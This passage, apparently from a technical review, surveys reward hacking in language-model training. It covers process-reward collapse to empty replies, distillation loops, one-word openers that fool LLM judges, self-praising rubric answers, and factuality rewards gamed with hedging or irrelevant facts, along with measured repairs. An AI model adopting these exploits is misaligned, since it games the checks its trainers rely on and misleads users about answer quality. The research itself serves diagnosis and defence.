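In a harsher test, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026, *Reward Under Attack*) trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 AIME, using process scores as the only reward. One of their scorers, from the company Skywork, estimates the chance of success after each step, and they used its estimate at the last step as the reward. During training this reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy peaked at 3 to 4%, or roughly one problem in the set.

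To find out what the model had learned, the researchers reworded its solutions to 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. The model's solutions scored 0.246 on average before training and 0.641 after, but rewording lowered the post-training score to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain from training (0.169 of 0.395).

Rewording does not normally lower a solution's score this much. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered the scores from a larger Skywork scorer by only 0.02 on average. The model therefore seems to have learned phrasing that raises this scorer's ratings. The remaining 57% of the gain is harder to interpret. It remained after rewording, but accuracy in training had barely changed, so it is not good evidence of better reasoning. It may reflect elaborate but faulty mathematics that the scorer rates highly however the model phrases it. The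 43% covers only the part of the gain that depended on wording, so the full extent of the hacking could well be larger.

The other scorer, a Qwen model trained to find the first mistake, failed differently. Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest score it gave to any step of a solution as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The model answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so the scorer did not penalise it. The PURE runs, which used a different scorer and a larger model, ended similarly, with the reply "Thank you."

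The researchers also used gradients to search for token strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. The attack worked strongly only against the smallest of the three scorers they tried.

The training runs show what can happen when conditions favour hacking. A model of this size can solve almost none of the AIME problems, so it has little chance of raising its score through better mathematics. Changing the wording or leaving out the mathematics is far easier. A stronger model, or the same model on easier problems, would have a better chance of raising its score by improving at mathematics.

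*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) provides some evidence that model size matters. Agrawal, Liu and Huang multiplied the step scores from the same Qwen scorer into one reward and trained two models on it. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model ended at 31% accuracy, compared with 71% when it was rewarded for correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 92% with either reward. Size did not remove the danger altogether, since some of the PURE runs that ended in empty replies used 7-billion-parameter models.

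### Later returns to process rewards

Since DeepSeek-R1, researchers have looked for ways to use judgements of reasoning without letting a flawed scorer dominate training. Agrawal and colleagues kept correct answers as the main reward and used step scores only when every sampled answer to a problem was wrong. A model learns nothing from answer rewards in that case, which is common with weak models. Before training, their smaller model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the problems in the MATH dataset.

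For those problems, VeriGate credits each step with the sum of its own and later scores, then compares that credit with the average across all steps in the group. Adding the same amount to every step's credit, or multiplying all the credits by the same positive number, therefore changes nothing. A habit that raises all the credits equally earns no reward, but padding that helps only some solutions can still earn one. The same summing rule wrecked the early PURE runs, so it is important to restrict when it applies. On AMC, a set of competition problems, the smaller model reached 27.7% with the restriction, 7.2% without it, and 15.1% with answer rewards alone.

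Most of that benefit came from the restriction. Applying it to the single multiplied score brought the model to 25.3% on AMC, so separate credit for each step added only 2.4 points. For the larger model, VeriGate's gains over answer rewards ranged from zero to about 4 points across six benchmarks.

A second scorer helped expose the hacking. The model trained on the multiplied score averaged 0.51 from the scorer used in training but only 0.03 from an independent one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, so it was less closely fitted to the quirks of one scorer. The two models still got almost the same share of answers right, 1.7% and 1.6%.

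DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning in November 2025. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain that a correct final answer can come from faulty logic or a lucky mistake, and that many proofs have no numerical answer to check. They trained a verifier to read a whole proof, list its problems and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians graded the first examples, and the verifier received more reward the closer its score came to theirs.

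That reward could also be exploited, because a verifier grading a flawed proof could earn full marks by giving the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker to judge whether the reported problems existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the checker's rating, so that reports with invented problems no longer earned full marks. The checker's average quality rating for the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the verifier's scores.

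The model that writes the proofs also has to review its own work. Its reward is

$$R = 0.76\,R_{\text{proof}} + 0.24\,R_{\text{review}}$$

provided it follows the required format. $R_{\text{review}}$ is high when the model's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the problems it reports are real. A worthless proof with an accurate review earns 0.24. The same proof with a review that calls it perfect earns nothing.

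As the proofs improved, the team kept retraining the verifier on new proofs that were hard for it to judge. The team generated many independent reviews of each proof and checked the reported problems. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely. With a lot of computing power for searching and checking, the resulting model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university competition where the best human score was 90.

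This design addresses two of DeepSeek's three earlier objections. The automatic reviews reduce the need for human labels, and giving each proof a single score avoids having to define a step. The third objection still applies, and the team accepts the expense of repeatedly retraining the verifier so that it can keep up with the model. DeepSeek had therefore gone back to judging the reasoning, but not to rewarding each step.

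## Per-token rewards from a teacher model

In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores every token that a student model writes. This requires no human labels and no separately trained reward model. The teacher processes the student's answer in a single pass, without writing anything itself, and computes the probability it would have given each token. The token's score, $\log \pi_{\text{teacher}} - \log \pi_{\text{student}}$, serves directly as its advantage. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the student gives it 0.25, the token scores +0.69. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher only 0.001, the token scores −6.2.

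In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model was asked a question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero because the ice cubes melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning were penalised. A single score for the whole answer could not have singled them out. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. Each token's score depends on how likely that token is under the teacher model, given the student's own text, whether or not that text makes sense.

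*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes three versions. One compares the student and teacher over the whole vocabulary at every position. Another takes less compute because it compares them over only the few tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The most widely adopted version uses only the token that the student wrote. In all three, the student's average score reaches its maximum of zero when its probabilities match the teacher's. The student can achieve this by reasoning as the teacher would, or by writing text on which the two models happen to agree.

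### Leaving out later tokens

Each token also affects the scores of the tokens after it, since it becomes part of the text on which both models base their probabilities. An exact calculation would credit a token with its own score plus the scores of all later tokens. Most implementations use only the token's own score.

*Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the shortcut is biased, because it leaves out a token's influence on the rest of the answer, but makes the updates less noisy. If scores and gradients stay within fixed bounds, the worst-case variance of an update grows with the square of the answer's length under the shortcut and with the fourth power under the exact calculation. For an answer ten times as long, the worst-case variance rises 100-fold under the shortcut and 10,000-fold under the exact calculation.

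These are upper limits, so Fu and colleagues also ran a small test in which a network learned to move a point along a line to a target. With immediate scores only, the point moved towards the target. With full credit for later scores, the updates were noisier and the point often drifted away and settled elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab likewise found no practical benefit from giving credit for later tokens, though it calls this more correct mathematically.

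The bias matters for reward hacking because a token that leads to a bad continuation isn't penalized for it. If an unnecessary "wait" starts a thousand-token loop, the reward for "wait" depends only on how likely it was at that point.

### Padding and stopping early

*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) identifies two ways in which a student can raise its average score by changing the length of its answers. The first is to add filler. Suppose a wrong answer of 200 tokens has a total score of −40, or −0.2 per token. If the student adds 800 tokens that score zero, the average rises to −0.04, but the mistake is still there. In general, if the $m$ original tokens have a total score of $S$ and the student adds $n$ filler tokens that average $f$, the answer averages $(S + nf)/(m + n)$. This approaches $f$ as $n$ grows, however bad the original tokens were.

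The second way is to stop early. Suppose a 20-token opening beginning "We are given the problem" scores +0.1 per token, and the 180 tokens of reasoning that should follow score −0.1 each. The full answer averages −0.08, while the opening alone averages +0.1.

Both patterns appeared in training on mathematics problems. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, the student's answers grew until they hit the length limit. The cut-off answers contained no valid result, so accuracy collapsed while the measured advantage kept rising. In another run, the student eventually wrote only very short, safe openings, which also earned a high advantage.

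The averages explain why the measured advantage rose, but they do not fully explain why the student changed. Training gives each token only its own score, so filler is not directly rewarded for diluting a penalty. The effect is indirect. If the training software divides each answer's update by its length, mistakes in the 1,000-token version get one-fifth of the correction they would get in the 200-token version. Early stopping is harder to explain this way, because the token that ends the answer also has a score, and a teacher that rarely stops after one sentence would penalise that token heavily.

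Answers also grow longer when each answer gets a single score, so length growth alone does not prove that token scores are the cause. The stronger evidence is that advantage and accuracy moved in opposite directions.

### When the teacher rates a loop as likely

Fu and colleagues followed one answer from a run that mixed mathematics with household tasks in a text-based simulation. The student reached a valid answer but kept going, adding words such as "implies" and "confirm". It then repeated "wait" many times and eventually produced malformed text. The teacher still gave many of these tokens a high probability, so the scores did little to discourage them. Language models tend to continue patterns already in the text, so after a row of "wait" tokens, another "wait" is likely.

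In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. On a fixed set of problems, the share of answers containing repetitive loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% after. One answer repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. When the researchers fed the models a phrase repeated 16 times, the gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities shrank by a factor of 63. When given the start of a student's loop, the teacher continued it 93% of the time.

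In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab called this kind of score "unhackable", arguing that a small gap always means the teacher would probably behave in the desired way. Loops are a counterexample, because the student can shrink the gap by changing the text the teacher continues.

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, showed that the problem can be visible before training starts. They compared a successful pair of models with a failing pair from *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026). For each pair, they ranked the untrained student's answers by average advantage and divided them into ten equal groups. In the successful pair, answers in the higher groups were shorter and more often correct, with no severe repetition. In the failing pair, answers in the higher groups were longer and more repetitive, and accuracy was close to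 zero even in the top group.

One top-group answer in the failing pair, to a problem about the length of a walk, consisted almost entirely of "T 10", repeated more than 2,000 times until it reached the 8,192-token limit. Such answers were rare before training made them common.

| Model | Correct | Average length in tokens | Reached length limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful pair: teacher | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
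| Student before training | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Student after training | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Failing pair: teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

The failing teacher almost never wrote such text itself, so the quality of a teacher's own answers is a poor guide to how well it scores another model's. The training curves didn't reveal the problem either, since loss and advantage settled as smoothly in the failing run as in the successful one. Accuracy in the failing run rose from 0.2% to 5.4%, so the student learned some mathematics while its writing deteriorated.

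Using a bigger teacher does not reliably solve the problem. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern with teachers of 8 billion and 30 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues compared the average token scores of correct and wrong answers. Their strongest teacher gave wrong answers higher scores, and the untuned student learned less from that teacher than from a weaker one.

### Repairs and their measured gains

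The table gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. The benchmarks and models differ between studies, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Repair | Study | Accuracy without and with the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Clip extreme scores | Wang and colleagues | 28.1% to 28.6% (1.7B teacher); 26.7% to 28.1% (4B teacher) |
| Compress scores with a logarithm | Wang and colleagues | 28.1% to 30.4% (1.7B teacher); 26.7% to 26.8% (4B teacher) |
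| Mask special tokens | Fu and colleagues | 36.4% to 40.7% (mathematics only); 34.8% to 36.6% (mixed tasks) |
| Compare the teacher's 32 likeliest tokens | Fu and colleagues | 36.4% to 41.7% (mathematics only); 34.8% to 41.7% (mixed tasks) |
| Ignore answers that reach the length limit | Cui and colleagues | 10.16% to 13.24% (4B teacher); 10.41% to 10.92% (8B); 10.49% to 13.07% (30B) |

Clipping replaces any score beyond a fixed limit with the limit. Log compression replaces a score $a$ with $\operatorname{sign}(a)\log(1+|a|)$, which turns −6 into about −1.9 and −60 into about −4.1. It keeps the order of the scores and barely changes small ones, much as search formulas with saturation give each extra repetition of a keyword less weight. Both methods reduce the influence of extreme scores. In one of Yu and colleagues' runs, the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores supplied nearly half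 of the total gradient. Wang and colleagues suggest that clipping worked better with the stronger teacher because that teacher's extreme scores mixed useful signals with irrelevant habits. Most of the gains from these methods are small, and the clipping limits need tuning for each pair of models.

Bounding the scores does not remove loops. Yu and colleagues trained only on the tokens where the student's probability most exceeded the teacher's, and limited the penalty for each one. Accuracy rose from 6.9% to 18.6%, but answers still averaged about 23,600 tokens. Tokens in a loop already score close to zero, so limiting large penalties does not affect them. The researchers then added direct training on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at positions where the student gave them too little probability. This cut the average length to 7,300 tokens and raised accuracy to 20.3%.

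Comparing several likely tokens makes an update less dependent on the one token that the student sampled. It still misses loops, because inside a loop the two models agree on the alternatives too. It also helped only when Fu and colleagues stopped the student from sampling very improbable tokens, which can lead it into text that the teacher scores unreliably. On the 2024 AIME, the standard method scored 20.4%, the comparison alone 17.7%, and the comparison with restricted sampling 23.6%.

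Special tokens cause a more mundane error. A student may write the tag that opens its reasoning as three tokens, while the teacher splits the same characters in different places. The teacher then gives the student's first piece a low probability, and training penalises a tag that both models would have written. Masking removes such tokens from the update. Mathematics scores rose by 4.3 points with masking, but the size of the gain is uncertain because more than three-quarters of it came from one 30-problem test, where correct answers rose from three to eight.

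Cui and colleagues instead removed whole answers from training if they reached the length limit. This stopped the collapse, even though only about 10% of the sampled answers remained. The rule can still miss a loop that ends before the limit. Another top-group answer repeated a meaningless string more than 2,000 times and stopped at 6,465 tokens. Starting from a student already trained on worked examples did better, reaching 16.38%, partly because that student was stronger from the outset.

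### Compared with outcome rewards

Distillation often beats outcome-reward training, especially with these controls. Thinking Machines Lab cites Qwen team results in which reinforcement learning brought a model to 67.6% on the 2024 AIME in 17,920 GPU hours, while distillation brought it to 74.4% in 1,800. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the untuned student averaged 22.4% with outcome rewards, 28.1% with plain distillation from the smaller teacher, and 30.4% with log compression.

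These comparisons leave out the training needed to produce the teacher. In Yu and colleagues' most closely matched pair, the student reached 45.7% with plain distillation and 46.7% with their repairs, against 37.8% with outcome rewards. But the teacher, which scored 49.2%, was itself the product of reinforcement learning on the same starting model. Distillation passed on most of the gains from that longer run with less training.

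The advantage disappears when the two models are far apart. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher and an untuned 1.7-billion-parameter student, Yu and colleagues measured 6.9% for plain distillation, no better than before training, and 16.3% for outcome rewards. Their repaired method reached 20.3%. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the positive token scores but replaces the negative ones with a direct push towards the teacher's probabilities. This method reached 18.3% in the same test.

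Controls such as clipping do not always bring distillation up to the level of outcome rewards. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Refined Distillation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the student averaged 37.1% with outcome rewards and between 35.8% and 36.0% with plain distillation, clipping or comparing several tokens. On three programming benchmarks, the distilled models led by less than one point.

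Jiang and colleagues trace the weakness to answers that already contain a mistake. After a mistake, the teacher may give a high probability to a word such as "Wait" or "Actually", which would begin a correction. If the student writes something else, the teacher computes its next probabilities from the student's faulty text, so it keeps favouring the start of a correction and never provides the rest. This may also help explain the rows of "wait", since a student can learn to write the opening word without learning to make the correction.

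They solve this by having the teacher rewrite the whole answer before scoring begins. The student then trains on the corrected version, which raised the mathematics average to 37.9%. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) instead weights each token that the teacher favours by its effect on the student's expected task reward. A token that lowers the chance of success receives a negative weight, however likely the teacher rates it.

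## Words and stock phrases that raise a score

A teacher's token scores can reward a loop because each token has its own score. A particular word can also raise the score when the whole answer gets a single one, and most of the clearest cases involve this kind of reward. Website owners relied on a similar effect when they stuffed pages with keywords.

Training can single out a word without scoring it separately, because the policy writes many answers and compares their scores. Suppose a phrase appears in a share $p$ of the answers to a prompt and adds $\delta$ to the score, whatever else the answer contains. The average score then rises by $p\delta$. An answer with the phrase beats the average by $(1-p)\delta$, and an answer without it falls short by $p\delta$. For a token that is equally common in both kinds of answer, the two effects cancel:

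$$p(1-p)\delta - (1-p)p\delta = 0$$

A policy can learn to exploit a phrase even when each answer gets a single score, as long as the scorer reacts to the phrase, because only the phrase gains consistently. If a quarter of the answers contain it and it adds 0.2 to the score, each use earns an average advantage of +0.15, before any division by the standard deviation. Other differences between the answers add noise, so the policy needs more samples to find the phrase than it would with token-level rewards.

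### Scoring every one-word reply

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) measured which words reward models favour. The researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of a public leaderboard. They used the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the reply, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. These reward models score whole replies, but when the reply is one token long, the outcome reward and the token-level reward are the same.

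Even two models from the same developer had different favourites.

| | Gemma-based model, 2 billion parameters | Llama-based model, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Among the highest | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "wonder" | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION" |
| Among the lowest | Words for violence, and slurs | Fragments of computer code |

Capitalisation alone could change a score. The Llama-based model gave "LOVE" 3.25 and "love" 2.28, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations of its scores. Both models also gave very low scores to some terms for minority groups. Christian and colleagues suspect that these terms appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data.

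To compare the models with people, the team used about 7,500 items from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The reported correlations imply that two reward models put roughly 78% of pairs in the same order, and that a reward model matched the visitors' order on roughly 65%. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but another ranked "Sports bra" first and another the book title "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The visitors are not a representative sample, so their ranking is a weak standard of correctness. The disagreement between models is more informative, because it shows that a word that raises the score under one model may not raise it under another.

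The wording of the question also mattered. When it asked for the best thing ever, nine of the ten models separated positive words more sharply than negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, five did the reverse. A few replies scored highly on both questions, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". "Depends" is a defensible answer to either question, but "sonder" can hardly be correct for both.

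More common words also tended to score higher. For the "best" question, this held in all ten models, but in only two after Christian and colleagues adjusted for common words being more positive. For the "worst" question, it held in eight models after the same adjustment. The researchers suggest that this bias comes from pretraining, where a model learns to predict common words more often.

They also used gradients to search for longer replies that one reward model would score highly. The results were ungrammatical and often included emoji or remarks that the question was subjective. One high-scoring answer to the "worst thing" question ended "This famous response WINS!" A policy kept close to its starting model would rarely write such text, so the results show weaknesses in the reward model but don't show that a policy would learn to exploit them during training.

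### Empty replies that pass an answer check

Policies do learn to use simpler phrases during training. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model acted as judge. It received the question, the policy's reply and the correct answer, and returned a yes or no for the whole reply. The policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted of openers such as "Solution", which the judge kept accepting. The policies trained on step scores in mathematics had collapsed in much the same way, but this judge had been given the correct answer.

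The team then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten replies with no content. Each reply was a blank space, a punctuation mark or an opener. The table shows how often the judges accepted them.

| Judge | Average | Highest for one reply on one question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
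| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, trained on 160,000 judged answers | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus 20,000 empty openers marked wrong | 0.1% | 2.9% |

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer models. The right-hand column matters more for training, because one reply that works is enough for a policy to exploit.

To make the 20,000 extra examples, Zhao and colleagues had a model write solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. None of the examples matched the ten test replies. The retrained judge still agreed with human graders about as well as before. Most of the improvement over the original 7-billion-parameter model came from ordinary training in judging answers, which cut the average from 12.6% to 1.1%. The extra examples mainly reduced the worst case.

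These rates may not hold during training, because they were measured on fixed replies and a policy keeps searching for new ones. The mathematics checker, for example, looked accurate until a policy trained against it. Zhao and colleagues also found that phrases close in meaning to the known ones could fool GPT-4o.

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to empty replies, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more of these replies. Asking the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average acceptance rate for empty replies to 50.9%, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4%.

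Hiding the question from the judge helped far more. On school-level word problems, it cut the larger model's acceptance rate from 87.6% to zero. Perhaps a judge that sees the question tends to check whether the reference answer solves it instead of comparing that answer with the reply. Hiding the question works best for mathematics. On general reasoning questions, where a judge often needs the question to interpret a reply, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%.

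### From a slight preference to a verbal habit

People's judgements can favour particular words as well. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared two versions of a small Llama model, one only pretrained and the other also trained on instructions and human preferences. They gave both versions the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and had them write the rest. The pretrained version used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and "underscore" 4.3 times, while the version with further training used them 51.4 and 124.9 times.

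The use of "nuanced" increased by more than 8,000%, but the first model used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. A more reliable finding is that 814 words were significantly more common in the second model's text than in the first's, and all but one of them were also more common than in the real abstracts. The two versions differ in more than human feedback, so the comparison cannot prove that feedback caused the change.

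Juzek and Ward therefore tested directly whether people prefer the overused words. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, and showed them 30 pairs of abstracts matched for content and length. One abstract in each pair contained many of the overused words. After exclusions for inattention and haste, participants favoured that abstract in 52.4% of 4,039 choices.

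Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but their main test treats every choice as independent, although each person made up to 20. Their regression, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. The preference is therefore small and uncertain. It also reversed for pairs with "nuanced", where only 46.6% chose the wordier style, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward's earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), found a similar aversion to text containing "delve".

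Even a slight preference could have a large effect after training. With the reward model described earlier, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. If training fully optimises the reward minus the drift penalty, the odds of writing text $a$ instead of text $b$ become

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(b)}\, e^{(r_a-r_b)/\beta}$$

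A penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the starting odds by 2.6, and a weight of 0.02 by about 120. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, and a reward model may learn a stronger or weaker preference than people have. Preference optimisation, which Meta used for Llama 3, is based on the same formula and also relies on comparisons of whole texts.

A reward for a general style can have the same result. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of mentioning goblins spread through several of the company's models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. An optional personality called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

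The personality's instructions asked for playful language, which explains part of the difference. OpenAI then examined the reward meant to encourage that personality. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above other outputs for the same problem. OpenAI describes scores for whole outputs, not single tokens, and an answer that mentions a goblin may be more playful throughout, so the comparison does not prove that the word itself earned the extra reward. As the calculation with $p$ and $\delta$ shows, a word that accompanies a rewarded quality can still become more common.

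The company applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. OpenAI also found many creature words in the examples it used for later fine-tuning, so one model's overuse of these words could be passed on to the next through training data. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training and mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never offered the personality. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

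### Scoring against a checklist

A rubric reward makes the judgement more explicit. For each prompt, the designer writes a list of criteria, such as "mentions the main side effects", and gives each one a weight $w_j$. A judge model sets $g_j$ to 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and to 0 otherwise. A common formula is

$$R = \frac{\sum_j w_j g_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}$$

Negative weights in the rubric penalise faults. The rubric scores the qualities of an answer separately but does not show where in the text they occur, and training still uses a single number for the whole answer.

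In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) to score its answers. To track how this reward goes wrong, they took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit at regular intervals and counted how many a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected.

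| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only about 10% of all medical criteria, which was a poor guide to how many of the new credits would be false. The 53,447 false credits fell into three groups of similar size. The judge credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some, treated an unstated point as stated, or accepted the right general topic in place of a precise claim. The third error lets an answer earn the reward for an explanation by just mentioning the topic.

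Even after training with the better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The judges in both comparisons are also models, and Mahmoud and colleagues treat the panel as a stronger reference rather than the truth.

A fixed list also becomes easier to exploit as training goes on. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write short stories. With a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum while story quality stopped improving. The model repeated phrases more often and inserted non-English words in some stories. In separate runs that rewarded one criterion, such as a coherent plot, overall quality rose until about step 100 and then fell,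 though the rewarded criterion kept improving.

Motwani and colleagues responded by adding a criterion every 100 steps and having a frozen copy of the original model compare stories in pairs. The new stories beat the original model's in 73.9% of automated comparisons, against 57.5% with the fixed rubric, and three professional annotators preferred them 70.5% of the time. Most of the gain in fiction came from comparing pairs, which reached 69.6% without the added criteria. On health questions, where the criteria are easier to check, most of the gain came from adding them gradually. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes criteria with loopholes, which need rewriting, from tricks that no criterion covers, which need a new one.

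### Answers that praise themselves

Some policies learn to score well on a checklist by stating that their answers satisfy it. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 rubrics. When they inspected answers from early runs that had suspiciously high rewards, they found that the answers often opened with a compliment on the user's question or contained remarks about their own merits, such as being well structured.

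Huang and colleagues added a separate check for both habits and set the entire reward to zero whenever it found either one. With a smaller deduction, the habit might still have raised the reward. They report that sudden jumps in reward no longer ruined training and that runs could continue for longer, but they give no figures for the effect. The check looks for specific patterns, so it may miss a new form of self-praise, much as the repetition detector in the PURE experiments missed near-synonyms.

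Self-praise reached an extreme in *OPD Before RL* (2026), where Wang, Shi and colleagues compared two ways to prepare a model for training with a rubric reward. One model imitated answers from a stronger teacher that was given the rubric. The other went through on-policy distillation from a teacher that was also given the rubric. Both then trained on the same rubric reward, with one score per answer.

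After 600 steps on science questions, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers and 1.7% of the second's. One flagged answer to a request for a derivation contained claims that it was "at least 7000 words long" and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks and gave 0.648 to the other model's answer, which set out equations. The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, telling it not to give credit for such claims alone. The first model's overall score dropped from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

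The reward that encouraged self-praise was therefore an outcome reward, and the model with token-level training beforehand exploited it far less. This does not show that token-level feedback protects models in general. The teacher that wrote the imitated answers was trying to satisfy a rubric it could see, so its answers may have taught the first model to refer to the rubric, and the outcome reward could then have reinforced the habit. The gap was also much smaller in the paper's main comparison, where a different judge had to quote supporting text from each answer. In that comparison, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 after imitation and 0.829 after distillation, and the 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.682 and 0.735.

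## Hedging, omission and filler under claim-by-claim factuality rewards

Factuality rewards split an answer into separate claims and check each one against outside sources. They are meant to be stricter than a judge with a checklist, which can give credit for a bare mention of a topic. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) scored answers with a checker called VeriScore. A language model extracts the verifiable claims, a search engine retrieves evidence for each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports the claim. The original software took about two minutes per answer. By running the steps in parallel, the team cut this to under five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning.

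The checker returns the total number of claims, $T$, and the number that the evidence supports, $F$. The designer still has to choose how to combine these counts into a reward. Suppose a user asks about the life of a little-known painter, and the model's draft contains ten claims, seven of them supported.

| Version of the answer | Supported claims | Precision, $F/T$ | $F/(T+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
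| Original draft | 7 of 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| One safe claim | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Three unsupported claims removed | 7 of 7 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Draft plus 20 true facts about painting | 27 of 30 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Only the 20 facts about painting | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Precision gives one safe sentence the same full marks as the corrected biography, and the safe sentence is much easier to write. Counting supported claims removes the incentive to write only the safe sentence, but it ranks the padded draft first and scores 20 facts about painting in general above seven about the painter. The last column is the formula that Chen and colleagues used, with 1 added to avoid dividing by zero. The extra 1 also lowers the score of very short answers. The formula doesn't account for relevance, and the answer that ignores the question gets the highest score.

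### True but irrelevant

Chen and colleagues saw this happen in early experiments. When asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and went on to list correct facts about immigration law. The team therefore designed a reward with three parts:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu w$$

The second term rewards detail. In the third, $w$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer over a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with several settings of the two weights. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The figures are averages over six benchmarks.

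| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
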